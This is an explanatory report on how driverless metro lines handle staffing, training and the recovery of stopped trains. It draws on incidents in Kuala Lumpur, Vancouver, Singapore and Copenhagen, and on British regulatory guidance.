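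RATP dealt with boredom on Line 14 by rotating its supervisors. They spent several days in the control room, then several days out on the line managing station staff and going to trains that had broken down. RATP also limited their postings to two or three years for assistants and three to five for principal supervisors, so that they had time to become skilled without settling into a routine. Because the supervisors also worked on the line, RATP needed about 45 of them, compared with about 20 to 25 for the control room alone.

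Rotation keeps people in touch with the railway, but it also spreads rare incidents among more of them. Dunant put three supervisors in the control room at a time. If a particular emergency happens once a year and all 45 take equal turns, each supervisor will be on duty for it once in 15 years on average. An assistant who stays for three years has slightly less than a one-in-five chance of dealing with it, so most assistants can only get experience of it through training.

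### Training and drills

Metro Service in Copenhagen trains its traffic controllers for 24 weeks, or about 120 working days. Community of Metros puts the average for new metro drivers at 100 working days, so removing the driver has not made the remaining job quick to learn. Metro Service's training for passenger information operators is shorter, listed as six weeks on one of the company's pages and three months on another.

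Community of Metros also found that metros with longer driver training had fewer delays caused by staff. This is only a correlation, and well-run metros may simply be better at both training drivers and avoiding delays. The finding is still consistent with the idea that practice matters, and metros increasingly use simulators to let drivers practise safely.

RATP Dev recommends simulated crises and repeated drills for control-centre teams, along with tests of how staff pass problems up to their managers. It argues that incidents can escalate quickly without a driver on the train, so people in the control room and on the line need to have practised their responses. Teams also have to retrain when the technology changes. When RATP replaced Line 14's automatic control system, it ran 2,500 hours of tests and taught staff to use the new system.

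Large exercises test whether the control room can work with other staff and outside agencies. In the early hours of 24 January 2026, about 170 people took part in one on Singapore's unattended North East Line. The Land Transport Authority's *Joint Exercise by LTA and Public Transport Operators to Ensure Operational Readiness* (2026) describes a scenario in which a train stalled in the tunnel between Kovan and Serangoon while planned work was already disrupting another line at Serangoon. The operator, SBS Transit, activated its incident plan, called in free replacement buses and sent staff to direct passengers. Police and the civil defence force also took part.

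The authority judged the operators well prepared overall and promised a more detailed review. It assessed how they reported and managed the incident, provided buses, and ran the affected stations and bus stops. The exercise took place during the hours reserved for engineering work, so staff did not also have to manage the line's normal traffic. It was only the eleventh in the series since 2012, so no single controller gets much practice from these exercises. Controllers would have to get the rest in regular simulator sessions, including practice at using a few alarms and camera pictures to work out why a train has stopped.

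## Getting a stopped train moving again

Once controllers know why a train stopped, they have to get it moving or send another train to move it. The fault may clear itself in seconds. If it doesn't, staff have several options, and the slower ones generally leave the train with less automatic protection than it had before. Passengers usually stay on board, because walking them along the track is slow and has its own risks.

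### From a retry to a rescue train

The options below are in rough order of effort. They come from the British guidance, practice in Dubai and plans in Singapore. A railway may skip some steps or lack the equipment for them. The times are assumptions for a train stopped about 500 metres from a station, because the British regulator leaves time limits to each operator.

| Step | Trigger | Who acts | Protection that remains | Assumed time before the train moves | How it fails |
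|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | A door is blocked or a computer drops out | Equipment | All | Under 1 minute | The fault persists |
| Remote reset | Retries fail, but the train still responds | Controller | All | 1–3 minutes | The train stops responding, or the controller misjudges the cause |
| Slow automatic movement | The train can drive itself, with some function lost | Controller authorises, train drives | Automatic protection and a low speed | 3–5 minutes | The control computers are dead |
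| Driving by hand | The train cannot drive itself | Attendant and controller | Reserved track and a low speed, plus automatic protection if it works | 10–20 minutes | The attendant arrives late or drives the wrong way |
| Protection bypass | A fault in the protection equipment holds the brakes on | Attendant and controller | Reserved track, a low speed and the attendant's eyesight | 10–20 minutes | Staff are mistaken about where a train is |
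| Rescue train | The train cannot move under its own power | Staff on both trains | Reserved track, a low speed and the rescue train's brakes | 30 minutes or more | Staff cannot couple the trains or release the brakes |

An automatic retry often means switching to a spare. Trains on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line have two onboard control units, and the second takes over if the first fails, according to Mohsen's *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (2021). The train can then keep running, but a second fault will stop it, so the operator has good reason to take it out of service.

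A remote reset works only if the train can still receive commands, and some resets also depend on who is on board. The Office of Rail and Road lets controllers remotely close the doors of an out-of-service train only after a thorough check that no passengers remain.

If the train has lost some equipment but can still drive itself, controllers may be able to send it slowly to the next station. The British regulator calls this a "limp home" configuration. This can also work in a power cut if the train carries its own power supply. Singapore's Rail Reliability Taskforce (2025), a group of transport authority officials and managers from the two rail operators, described emergency batteries that can take a train to the nearest station. Newer trains on two of Singapore's existing lines and trains on two future lines will have them, and the Taskforce wants them on every new train the country buys.

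### Driving by hand

When a train can no longer drive itself, an attendant has to take over. In an undated article from the early years of the Dubai Metro, Gulf News interviewed Mariam Al Safar, a supervisor who had driven its trains. She described roughly this procedure:

1. The controller tells the attendant to move the train by hand.
2. The controller reserves a stretch of track for the train, which keeps other trains out.
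3. The attendant goes to the driving console at the leading end and checks a screen for electrical, battery, air-pressure and other faults.
4. The attendant switches the train to manual and uses a second lever to accelerate and brake.
5. The attendant sounds the horn before setting off and before reaching a station, in case maintenance crews are on the track.

If a door is faulty, the attendant locks it by hand and tells passengers to leave by another one at the next station.

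Attendants driving manually on Dubai's main track were limited to 30 km/h and kept to 26 km/h to be safe. At these speeds a person can stop the train within the distance they can see, at least on straight, well-lit track. With a four-second reaction time and braking at 1.3 m/s², a train at 26 km/h stops in about 49 metres. From 80 km/h it needs 279 metres, much further than most people could see in a tunnel.

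If the automatic train protection still works, it can supervise an attendant driving by hand as it supervises the driver of a GoA 2 train. But if the fault is in the protection equipment itself, the equipment applies the emergency brake, and the train cannot move until someone resets or bypasses the equipment. After a bypass, the train's safety depends on the reserved track and on the attendant and controller understanding each other.

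### The methods the British regulator allows

The Office of Rail and Road lists three ways to recover a failed train once its passengers have left:

- **From the train.** A competent, authorised person drives from a console on board with a view of the track ahead.
- **From the control room.** A competent, authorised person drives the train remotely, again with a clear view of the track ahead.
- **With a recovery train.** Another train pushes or pulls the failed one. Its driver must have clear information about the path ahead, either from cameras on the failed train or from an assistant at its front who is in direct contact with the driver.

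The regulator requires the operator to set a maximum speed in advance for driving from the train or the control room. The third method uses an assistant because the driver of the pushing train can't see past the train in front. The assistant adds another conversation to an operation that already involves a driver and a controller.

In Singapore, by contrast, rescue trains push or haul a stalled train to the nearest station with the passengers still on board, then take it to the depot. The British regulator does not expressly forbid this. Its guidance provides for staff to reach a stalled train and "safely recover or evacuate" it, which leaves some room to move the train before evacuating it.

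Emptying the train before moving it keeps passengers off it while it has reduced protection, but they may have to walk through a tunnel. Moving it with them aboard usually gets them to a platform sooner, but exposes them to any mistake in the recovery.

Before staff can approach a stalled train, the operator has to make the train and the track leading to it safe. The voice links to every carriage have to keep working for at least as long as the operator's worst foreseeable incident would last, so a train without power needs enough battery capacity for controllers to talk to passengers throughout the recovery.

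### Proving the line clear

Removing the failed train does not prove that the track is fit for the next one. Something may have fallen off the train, or a member of staff may have left a tool behind. As well as its rules for long closures and repairs, the British regulator has a lighter one for incidents:

| Why unattended running stopped | What must happen before normal service resumes |
|---|---|
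| Any reason, for more than 24 hours | A train other than an unattended passenger train runs the whole line |
| Repairs, maintenance or an upgrade | A train without passengers runs through the closed section |
| An accident or other incident | Staff resolve the incident, and a competent person declares the undamaged section fit for use. The first unattended train may then run through at restricted speed |

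A failed train that blocks the line would probably count as an incident. The restricted speed must be low enough for the train's obstacle detector to stop it before a collision. The regulator does not require this first train to be empty, so the train waiting at the previous station can do the job with its passengers on board. That saves a lot of time at the peak, when most trains nearby are full.

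If the incident has damaged the track, the rule for repairs applies instead.

### A stopped train at the peak, minute by minute

Suppose a train's onboard control computers fail at 80 km/h and it stops 500 metres short of a station. Trains are due every two minutes, as in Copenhagen at peak times. An attendant at the station ahead can walk to the train.

| Minute | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
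| 0 | The emergency brake comes on, and the train stops 17 seconds later | Calculated from the Tyne and Wear Metro's braking rate |
| 0–1 | The backup computer tries to take over and fails | Assumed |
| 1–3 | Controllers hold the trains behind, speak to the passengers and try a remote reset | Assumed |
| 3 | The train has not confirmed that it is safe to move, so controllers treat it as failed | British rule; time assumed |
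| 3–5 | Controllers reserve the track and make it safe for the attendant | British and Dubai practice; time assumed |
| 5–13 | The attendant walks 500 metres to the train | Assumed pace of about one metre per second |
| 13–16 | The attendant boards, checks the console, and agrees the train's position and direction with the controller | Based on Dubai practice; time assumed |
| 16–17 | The attendant drives to the station at 26 km/h | Dubai speed; time calculated |
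| 17–19 | Passengers get off, and staff check that the train is empty | Assumed |
| 19–23 | The attendant drives to a siding 1.5 km away | Dubai speed; distance assumed |
| 23–26 | The next train checks a kilometre of track at 20 km/h, and normal running resumes | British rule; speed and distance assumed |

The passengers reach a platform after 17 minutes, and the line reopens after 26. By then, 13 more trains should have passed, or 18 at Line 14's peak interval of 85 seconds.

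Most of the passengers' wait is for someone to reach the train. An attendant already on board would save about eight minutes. Driving to the station at 18 km/h instead of 26 adds only half a minute.

The delay is much longer if the attendant finds that the train cannot move. If the train behind takes five minutes to return to a station, unload and come up to the failed train, and staff take another 15 to couple the two and release the brakes, passengers on the failed train would reach the station after about 38 minutes. The times for coupling are guesses, although the Rail Reliability Taskforce describes coupling as time-consuming. Singapore classes any delay expected to exceed 30 minutes as major.

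Real timings are hard to find, but in the Kelana Jaya line collision, a driver had reached a failed train and was moving it within 20 minutes after it stopped. That is consistent with the 16 minutes assumed here.

### Singapore's plan for a protection bypass

Between July and September 2025, 15 incidents disrupted or delayed trains in Singapore. A taskforce formed on 19 September found that the causes were unrelated. Some faults were in signalling, others in the power supply or the trains. The incidents occurred across the network, which includes lines older than the unattended North East Line, so they do not give a failure rate for unattended trains.

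The Taskforce recommended more backup and bypass systems so trains could keep running, or restart sooner, after a minor fault. A backup uses spare equipment to do the same job, while a bypass lets the train move without the failed equipment. A backup can therefore preserve full protection, but it costs more to install. The North East Line, for example, has two connections to the electricity supply and may have to run fewer or slower trains if one fails. The Taskforce wants to nearly double the capacity of the connection at the line's depot so that it can comfortably power the whole line.

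The most important proposed bypass is for automatic train protection. When a train in Singapore brakes because of a fault in its onboard signalling equipment, engineers currently have to check the equipment and resolve the fault before the train can move automatically again. With a bypass, someone could drive the train slowly to the next station while the checks continued. Passengers would get off there, and staff could then take the train out of service. The Taskforce says that Hong Kong, Taipei and Guangzhou already have such a bypass.

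Former senior managers from all three cities' metros sat on the five-member panel that advised the Taskforce. They would have known how such bypasses work in practice, but they may have favoured familiar arrangements. The Taskforce's case for the bypass includes no figures on how often those cities use it or how much time it saves, and no accident record.

The proposed speed limit is 18 km/h. With the same braking rate and reaction time as before, a train at that speed stops in about 30 metres, compared with 49 metres at Dubai's 26 km/h. It would take just over three minutes to cover a kilometre. The bypass would save less time on an unattended train than on one with a driver, because someone still has to get on board to use it.

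The Taskforce also looked at other causes of slow recovery. Points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, sometimes fail to lock in position. Staff can clamp them in place until engineers repair them overnight, but existing procedures then require trains to cross them very slowly. After studying Hong Kong and Taipei, the Taskforce concluded that trains could cross clamped points faster without reducing safety, though still below normal speed. It also wants rescue crews to be able to reach the coupling levers and brake valves without climbing down onto the track.

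Singapore began with changes to passenger information. *LTA and Rail Operators Will Progressively Implement Rail Reliability Taskforce Recommendations*, published by the Land Transport Authority on 13 February 2026, lists a webpage showing the state of every line and a trial of better signs at Serangoon station. The authority also planned to get replacement buses to stations faster and to begin renewing the North East Line's power supply in 2026. The protection bypass remained a subject for long-term study. The authority said it would move the coupling levers and brake valves, but the Taskforce had put that work more than five years away.

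Reliability has been good since then. AsiaOne's *MRT network hits 5th month of high reliability* (2026) reports that August was the tenth month in a row without a delay of more than 30 minutes, excluding the Thomson-East Coast Line. That run began before the Taskforce reported, so the Taskforce's recommendations cannot explain all of it. By October, trains were averaging 3.14 million km between failures, slightly below September's record, according to CNA's *Circle Line reliability falls 23% in October* (2026).

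Staff also get less practice at recovery when trains rarely fail. If the trains on one line run a combined five million kilometres a year, a failure rate like Singapore's means about one failure every seven or eight months. The Taskforce wants staff to rehearse the new recovery procedures regularly.

### Kuala Lumpur, 2021

On 24 May 2021, two trains collided head-on in a tunnel on the Kelana Jaya line. One was an empty train that had failed, with a driver moving it by hand. The other was running automatically with 213 passengers. Transport minister Wee Ka Siong presented the official findings on 10 June, and Mohsen gives a detailed account of his briefing:

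- **6.26 pm.** One of the two control units on Train 40 failed. Staff took the passengers off, and the train set out for the depot automatically, using its second unit.
- **8.13 pm.** The second unit failed too. The train lost contact with the control centre and stopped between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations, as its fail-safe design intended.
- **The recovery.** The operator sent a driver to reset both units and take the train past Kampung Baru to a point near Dang Wangi station, where automatic running could resume. Controllers reserved the track and held Train 81, with its passengers, at KLCC.
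- **The wrong direction.** The driver took Train 40 towards KLCC instead of away from it.
- **The release.** Controllers lifted the reservation too early, and Train 81 left KLCC on the same track. Malay Mail (2021) reports that it had been waiting for about ten minutes.
- **8.33 pm.** The trains collided.

Every passenger was hurt. MalaysiaNow (2021) reports 47 serious and 166 minor injuries. Mohsen says that 64 people went to hospital, including six who needed intensive care. Taking the passengers off Train 40 after its first fault probably prevented further injuries.

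The investigation committee, led by the transport ministry's top civil servant, found that both the driver and the controllers had disregarded critical procedures. The driver did not report the numbers marked on the track sections he passed, which would have shown the controllers the train's position and direction. Wee said that poor conditions in the tunnel might have kept the driver from identifying the numbers, but that the controllers should have asked for them. The controllers released Train 81 without confirming that Train 40 had returned to automatic running.

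Wee called the failure of both units a coincidence, and the ministry found no problem with the maintenance. An operator still has to plan for both failing, because the first fault had already left Train 40 without a backup.

With Train 40 no longer reporting its position, the reservation was the main barrier between the two trains. Once the controllers lifted it, the automatic system let Train 81 go. A driver who boards in a dark tunnel can easily lose their sense of direction, and a controller who can't see the train on a screen may assume it is following the plan. The driver and controller here could have caught each other's mistakes by exchanging a track-section number.

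The committee made 23 recommendations. Selangor Journal's *LRT train collision* (2021) reports that five were due within three months, 11 within three to six months, and seven after that. The early measures included:

- two drivers for any train moving by hand in a tunnel, with the second responsible for safety and compliance
- powerful torches for drivers
- checklists for drivers and controllers
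- a committee to check the signs and markers along the track

Later measures included regular retraining, simulations to test the procedures, and better electronic tracking of trains that had stopped communicating. Most of the early changes made existing procedures easier for staff to follow. A second driver may notice a wrong turn, but can also make the same mistake as the first. Better tracking would help more, because it could alert controllers to a train in the wrong place even if everyone in the tunnel was confused, but it was also among the measures that would take longest.

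A speed limit on the failed train alone would not have been enough. If a train driven by hand at 18 km/h is heading towards an automatic train travelling at 80 km/h, the two need about 220 metres between them to stop, even if the automatic train brakes immediately. If the automatic train is also limited to 18 km/h, they need about 40 metres. This strongly supports the British speed restriction on the first train through after an incident, although that train's obstacle detector would need extra range to allow for a train coming the other way.

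Singapore's proposed bypass would also put a train under manual control without signalling protection, but with its passengers still on board. The Taskforce listed collision-avoidance systems for study alongside the bypass. A system that worked independently of the failed signalling could warn the driver that another train was ahead, even if a controller had released that train by mistake.

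## Roving attendants and the evacuation of stopped trains

In the timed example of a train failing at the peak, passengers waited 17 minutes to reach a platform, and an attendant spent eight of those minutes walking along the track. A railway can shorten that walk by spreading its attendants along the line, as Copenhagen does, or avoid it by putting them on the trains, as Singapore often does. The delay matters because passengers will not stay in a stopped train indefinitely. In Vancouver in 2014, some passengers opened the doors and walked out after about half an hour.

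### What an attendant can do that a controller can't

A controller may see on a good camera that a bag strap is holding a door open, but only someone at the train can pull the strap out. If the door is broken, an attendant can isolate it, which means locking it shut and, on many trains, disconnecting it from the circuit that confirms the doors are closed. The attendant can also push on the door to check that the lock has held, which a controller can't do from the control room. The train can then leave with that door out of use.

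Much of an attendant's work is going to see what has happened. On Vancouver's SkyTrain, which has run without drivers since 1986, sensors at stations stop trains when something falls on the track. McNeil Management Services' *Independent Review* (2014), carried out for the region's transport authority, TransLink, reports about 450 of these alarms a month, almost 275 of which caused emergency braking. Most of the alarms were false. A bird could set off the optical sensors on one line, and a train running over a soft drink can could set off the pressure plates on the other.

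After each alarm, an attendant had to reach the platform, look at the track and clear the alarm, which took from three minutes to more than 15. McNeil worried that so many false alarms were making staff less responsive to real ones. He suggested cameras at the platform edge, but thought TransLink could delay installing them if attendants got there faster. For this job, at least, a controller with a better view can partly replace an attendant on the platform.

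In Copenhagen, stewards spend most of their time with passengers. Metro Service's *Working as a Metro Steward* describes answering questions, checking tickets and some light cleaning, but stewards must also be able to give first aid, evacuate passengers and drive a train by hand. They train for ten weeks, about half the average for a new metro driver, and that time also covers customer service, ticketing and preventing violence. Stewards need less driving practice than drivers because they move trains slowly under a controller's direction.

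### Copenhagen's stewards

Cox described how the Copenhagen metro placed its stewards in 2014. Each steward patrolled one section of line per shift, usually about three stations, while helping passengers and inspecting tickets. The aim was to reach any incident in less than ten minutes, so stewards had to avoid gathering in one place, which was most likely to happen when shifts changed.

Ten minutes is a tight target. The metro then had 22 stations on 21 km of line, so neighbouring stations were about a kilometre apart. A train that stopped halfway between two stations was 500 metres from a platform, or about eight minutes on foot. A steward already at either station could just reach it in time, if controllers made the track safe quickly. A steward two stations away had to catch a train first. Trains ran every two minutes at the peak, but at night the wait alone could be 15 minutes.

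When the metro opened in 2002, stewards rode the trains so that passengers would be confident of a quick recovery if something failed. The operator also hired guides to look after passengers, which left the stewards free to deal with technical problems. As the trains became more reliable, the metro needed fewer guides and moved to the patrols that Cox described. Managers kept reviewing staff performance during the change.

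This was a sensible order, because the delay caused by having staff further away depends on how often trains fail. An extra eight minutes' walk to each failed train adds 800 minutes of delay a year if there are 100 failures, and 80 if there are ten. A new line has no record from which to estimate its failure rate, so keeping staff close at first limits the delay to passengers if trains fail more often than expected.

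Taking stewards off the trains also made the metro depend more on reliable trains. Cox acknowledged that sending staff to a stalled train causes delay, but saw an advantage in separating staff from trains because the same number of stewards could spend more time with passengers.

### Singapore's rovers

Years after Singapore's North East Line opened as a driverless line, its operator, SBS Transit, began putting staff on every other train at peak hours, and later on every train throughout the day. These staff, whom the rail blog SGTrains calls rovers, can take over a failed train without having to walk to it.

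In December 2019, a newspaper reader, Martin Lee Ming Han, suggested reviewing whether driverless trains needed staff on board. Chua (2020), in *Manpower still needed for effective MRT operations*, replied for the Land Transport Authority, where he was a deputy chief executive. He gave these reasons for keeping them:

- They can troubleshoot a fault on the spot, so service recovers faster.
- They can drive the train to a platform so that passengers can get off safely.
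- They patrol the trains for security threats.
- They can help passengers who need it.

Chua put the most weight on delay. The operators deployed more of these staff at peak periods, when a delayed train affects the most people. He gave no figures for the time saved, but his reasoning fits the earlier example, where trains are due every two minutes and avoiding an eight-minute walk lets four more through. Saving eight minutes matters much less late in the evening, but a railway that staffs every train all day still pays for attendants then.

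The reply doesn't seem to have settled the matter for passengers. In another letter, Singh (2026) asked what the staff near the front of the trains were there to do. Most passengers see rovers only when the train is working and rovers have the least to do.

### How long a stopped train stays safe

A stationary train can't run into anything, but the people inside need air, light and information. An adult at rest gives off roughly 100 watts of heat, so the 500 people on a full SkyTrain produce about 50 kilowatts, as much as 25 household fan heaters. Air conditioning normally removes that heat, but it usually needs power from the track.

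When a train loses power, its batteries run only some of its systems. On Singapore's trains, they power the emergency lighting, ventilation fans and loudspeakers, according to the then transport minister's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Evacuation Protocols for Commuters* (Chee, 2024). SkyTrain's older carriages had no air conditioning even with the power on. Some of their windows opened, but McNeil thought passengers might not know this and recommended telling them during long delays.

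Passengers who are hot and don't know how long they will have to wait may decide to leave. On SkyTrain, this set off a chain of effects:

1. Passengers force a door open, and a sensor alerts the control centre.
2. Controllers can't see whether anyone is on the track, so they have to assume that someone is and cut the power.
3. Every train on that section loses its air circulation and lighting, including trains whose passengers had stayed put.
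4. More passengers decide to leave.

McNeil found that passengers leaving by themselves could turn a delay of five or ten minutes into one of several hours. Even if they left only one train, normal service could take over an hour to return. Controllers can't prevent these delays by leaving the power on, because someone could touch a live rail, so the railway has to persuade passengers to stay on the train.

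Regular information helps passengers on a stopped train. After the 2014 shutdowns, SkyTrain began making announcements as soon as a delay started and every two or three minutes afterwards. McNeil warned that people soon lose patience with a repeated recording and want facts they can use to plan or to tell others what is happening. A staff member at the train also reassures passengers that someone is dealing with the problem.

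### A controlled detrainment

Detrainment means taking passengers off a train between stations, usually onto the track or a walkway. The Rail Reliability Taskforce calls it a last resort. Chee said that in Singapore the operator first tries to fix the fault, then tries to get the train to a platform, and only then considers moving passengers onto the track.

The Office of Rail and Road requires an evacuation plan to be prepared in advance. It must work anywhere on the line, include timings and durations, cover communication with passengers, and avoid leaving people on a stationary train for long. The place of safety can be a station, another train or part of the railway itself. The plan must also keep control and get people out promptly, at least as well as if staff were on board.

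A member of staff on the train can start calming passengers at once, but on an unattended line, staff may take ten minutes to reach the train. Until then, the controller has to keep passengers on board by talking to them. This is one reason the regulator requires voice links that keep working for longer than the worst foreseeable incident.

Combining the British guidance with practice in Singapore and Vancouver, a controlled detrainment goes roughly as follows:

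1. Controllers stop other trains from approaching and reserve the track.
2. They switch off the power. Staff may also fit protective devices to the track equipment in case someone switches it back on by mistake.
3. Staff walk to the train, unless someone is already on board. They make sure it can't move off automatically before they open an emergency door, normally on the side where passengers face the least risk.
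4. A controller or attendant explains what is about to happen. McNeil also wanted attendants to tell passengers what to expect at the station, such as crowds and replacement buses.
5. Staff open the door and lead everyone to the nearest platform.
6. Staff search the track for people who have stayed behind and anything they have dropped.
7. Controllers restore the power and bring trains back into service.

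Staff cannot begin the search until the last passenger is off the track, and the power has to stay off until the search is finished. A wheelchair user may not be able to get down to the track at all, which is another reason to move the train if possible.

On 14 October 2020, a power failure stopped three trains on Singapore's driverless Circle Line, with 275 people on board. The Land Transport Authority's *Report on Power Disruption on North-South and East-West Lines* (2020) gives the times below for most of these steps.

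| Time | Event | Minutes since the power failed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.34 pm | Power fails, and three trains stop in the tunnels | 0 |
| 7.46 pm | SMRT, the operator, starts the detrainment procedure | 12 |
| 7.59 pm | Passengers begin leaving the trains | 25 |
| 8.00 pm | The power supply becomes available again, but SMRT keeps it off where people are on the track | 26 |
| 8.17 pm | Everyone has reached a platform | 43 |
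| 8.43 pm | Trains begin running again after safety checks | 69 |

The power came back one minute after the first passengers stepped down. If SMRT had known it would, it could have kept everyone on board and moved the trains. But controllers had judged that they could not restore power quickly, and waiting longer would have risked passengers leaving without help. Staff could prepare for a detrainment and still call it off until 7.59 pm, when the decision became hard to reverse.

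Conditions on the Circle Line were favourable because the three trains had stopped close to stations and carried about 90 people each. Earlier that evening, another power failure had stopped 12 trains on two older lines, which have staff in the cab. Those trains carried about 6,500 people, or about 540 each. Emptying 11 of them took 49 minutes from the time the first passengers left, compared with 18 minutes on the Circle Line.

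The twelfth train was on a viaduct, and staff had to stop leading people off it because of the risk of lightning. About 78 passengers stayed on board until the power returned and the train could take them to a platform, which they reached at 9.43 pm, two and three-quarter hours after the failure. A staff member on board could help keep them calm but couldn't give them a safe way off the viaduct.

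Passengers wanted more updates while staff prepared to evacuate the train, and SMRT agreed to provide them. The operators also run exercises, such as one in November 2025 in which SBS Transit simulated a power fault that stalled a North East Line train between Sengkang and Punggol. The Taskforce wants more volunteers to play passengers in such exercises, which would give staff practice at dealing with people who have questions or don't want to wait.

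### Vancouver, July 2014

In 2014, SkyTrain's Expo and Millennium Lines, which had 33 stations and up to 58 trains, shut down twice in five days for unrelated reasons. Both times, the trains lost contact with the computers that controlled them and stopped automatically.

On 17 July, a circuit board failed in the computer for one part of the network. Messages began at 4.38 pm, but staff did not realise until 4.50 pm that every train in that area had stopped. The newer spare boards had different connectors, so technicians had to take a board from a training simulator.

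At midday on 21 July, an electrician working alone on a power panel caused a short circuit with an uninsulated screwdriver. The control room lost its telephones, radio, loudspeaker system and cameras. The trains were still running, and one monitor still showed them, but the staff dealing with the emergency thought the trains had stopped. After 13 minutes, they reset the panel's main switch, which cut power to the train-control computers and stopped every train. If the staff had known the trains were running, they could first have used a procedure that brings every train to a station.

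| Event | 17 July | 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Trains stop | 4.38 pm | 12.25 pm |
| Some passengers begin leaving by themselves | After about 30 minutes | After about 30 minutes |
| Everyone is off the trains | 6.38 pm | About three hours after the shutdown, including a search of the whole line |
| Train-control computers work again | 7.50 pm | 1.13 pm |
| Normal service returns | 10.33 pm | 5.17 pm |

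Repairing the computers on 21 July took less than an hour, but recovering the trains took another four. The computers had lost track of the trains' positions, so staff had to drive each train to a set point and enter it into the system again. This took five to ten minutes per train, and even at five minutes each, 58 trains would take almost five hours. SkyTrain's 1994 control system upgrade left out an available function that would have restarted the trains automatically. Vancouver's newer Canada Line had this function.

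Attendants didn't reach the trains soon enough to stop people from leaving them. On 17 July, the first attendant reached a train after 24 minutes. Under the operating rules, staff could then drive only one train at a time. If each train took five minutes to reach a station, the seventh would have set off half an hour after the first. Some people who stayed on board waited nearly two hours for an attendant to lead them out.

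McNeil also criticised how the railway used its staff. It had 40 to 45 attendants and supervisors on duty across the network, and many of those who reached stations stayed to help there. But passengers on trains at platforms can usually get off without help, and in a major stoppage almost half the trains are at platforms. McNeil wanted attendants to go first to the trains stuck between stations, because no other staff were allowed to help passengers evacuate.

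The second shutdown also left controllers unable to make announcements or receive door and passenger alarms. They had no way of knowing who was on the track, so they cut the power everywhere. The fault was at the control centre, so batteries on the trains would not have solved this. McNeil recommended separating the communication systems so that one circuit could not disable all of them.

Nobody was hurt on either day. McNeil took this as evidence that the system was safe, and it does show that a walkway along the line is valuable. But both evacuations took place in summer daylight, and McNeil thought that one in the evening or in winter could have been more complicated. He recommended lights along the edge of the walkway.

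TransLink accepted all 20 of his recommendations, according to TransLink (2014), at an estimated cost of about C$71 million. These are the ones that bear most directly on getting people out:

| Recommendation | Estimated cost | Time to put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Let staff drive several trains by hand at once | Nominal | 2 months |
| Place staff within 10 minutes of any station, with a target of 20 minutes to reach a stopped train | C$1 million a year | 6 months |
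| Add the automatic restart function | C$5 million | 36 months |
| Light the edge of the walkway | C$5 million | 30 months |
| Improve the loudspeakers on trains and in stations | C$15 million | 60 months |
| Put signs, message boards and loudspeakers at station entrances | C$15 million | 48 months |

The rule change cost almost nothing and would have helped on both days, at least until controllers cut the power. The most expensive items were for informing passengers, but they are easy to justify because clear announcements can prevent the evacuation that slows everything else.

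The 20-minute target would get staff to most trains about ten minutes sooner than passengers began leaving them in 2014, though McNeil accepted that some places were too far from a station. He estimated that staffing every train would cost almost C$20 million a year, about 20 times as much as the better placement he recommended. Staff on board would still have been useful on both days, particularly when the loudspeakers failed, but major shutdowns were rare and McNeil had a cheaper way to shorten them.

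### The Circle Line, September 2024

Ten years later, a power failure stopped 11 trains in the Circle Line's tunnels during the evening peak. This time, the operator got everyone to a platform without having passengers walk along the tracks.

The disruption began on 17 September 2024, when a circuit breaker tripped in the system that cuts power to the track in an emergency. The maintenance team reset it but feared that it would trip again, according to SMRT's explanation, reported by Chai (2024) in *Circle Line disruption on Sep. 17 & 18 caused by power trip*. According to The Online Citizen's *SMRT cites protocol breach in 17 Sept Circle Line disruption*, the team then tried to replace the breaker while trains were running, without the required clearance from the head of Circle Line operations, and switched off the cabinet as a precaution, which tripped a second breaker and cut power to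 the entire line.

According to a Land Transport Authority statement reported by Mothership (2024), a Singapore news site, power was off from 5.50 to 6.05 pm. The batteries provided some lighting and ventilation, but no air conditioning. Once the power was back, staff had to recover the trains by hand, and by 6.30 pm they had driven all 11 to the next station.

The last passengers could therefore have waited up to 40 minutes, although those who contacted Mothership (2024) for an earlier article said they had been stuck for roughly 20 to 30. Chin (2024) reports in *Circle Line services resume after delay caused by power fault* that SMRT first announced the fault on Facebook at 6.11 pm, about 20 minutes after it happened. People were still heading for the stations in the meantime. SMRT later had to limit entry to prevent overcrowding, and full service returned only at about 7.40 pm.

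The 40 minutes in 2024 is close to the 43 it took to get everyone to a platform on the same line in 2020. But in 2024 staff recovered nearly four times as many trains, and passengers did not have to walk through a tunnel. This was mainly luck, because the power came back after 15 minutes instead of 26. If SMRT had started the detrainment procedure after 12 minutes, as it did in 2020, staff would probably still have been preparing when the power returned, and could have stopped. Preparing early takes some staff time, but it lets staff either evacuate the trains or keep waiting for power. The emergency batteries that Singapore is putting on newer trains would make the choice easier, because a train could reach a station without waiting for the power to return.

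SMRT said the repair should have waited until the line was closed. Vancouver's second shutdown also began with work on critical equipment during service hours, and McNeil had recommended doing all such non-emergency work at night. On 18 September, the day after the Circle Line failure, a fire in a power cabinet at the line's depot cut the power again, this time for about ten minutes. SMRT then began reviewing the design of the emergency shutdown systems with the Land Transport Authority and sped up the purchase of a replacement cabinet with better protection against failure. It also promised to communicate better with passengers.

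On 11 February 2025, another power trip affected 17 Circle Line trains. They began moving again within about five minutes, but the supervision system that regulates the trains responded slowly, which delayed the return to normal service. According to the Land Transport Authority, the same problem had last occurred in September 2024.

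## How many people a line needs, and what happens when many trains stop at once

In 2014, Vancouver's SkyTrain had enough attendants to send someone to each stopped train on an ordinary day, but not when nearly 60 trains stopped at once. The number of people a line needs therefore depends on both how many trains it has and how often they fail at the same time.

### Copenhagen's staff

Cox gives a useful count for one unattended metro. In 2014, Copenhagen had 34 trains on two lines, about 30 control-room staff, about 90 stewards and a similar number of technicians. At least five people worked in the control room during the morning and afternoon peaks. These figures produce very different ratios:

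| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Trains per person in the control room at the peak | About 7 |
| Trains per control-room employee | About 1 |
| Control-room staff and stewards per train | 3.5 |
| Control-room staff, stewards and technicians per train | About 6 |

Shifts explain most of the difference between the first two rows. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is about four and a half people on the 37-hour week that is the Danish norm, before allowing for holidays, sickness and training. Five such posts would take at least 23 people, so a staff of 30 is about what one would expect.

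Each steward covered about three stations, so the metro's 22 stations needed seven or eight stewards at a time, or roughly 35 to fill those posts around the clock. The other 55 presumably covered absences, training and busier hours. The total of about 90 had changed little since 2007, when METRO Magazine put it at nearly 100.

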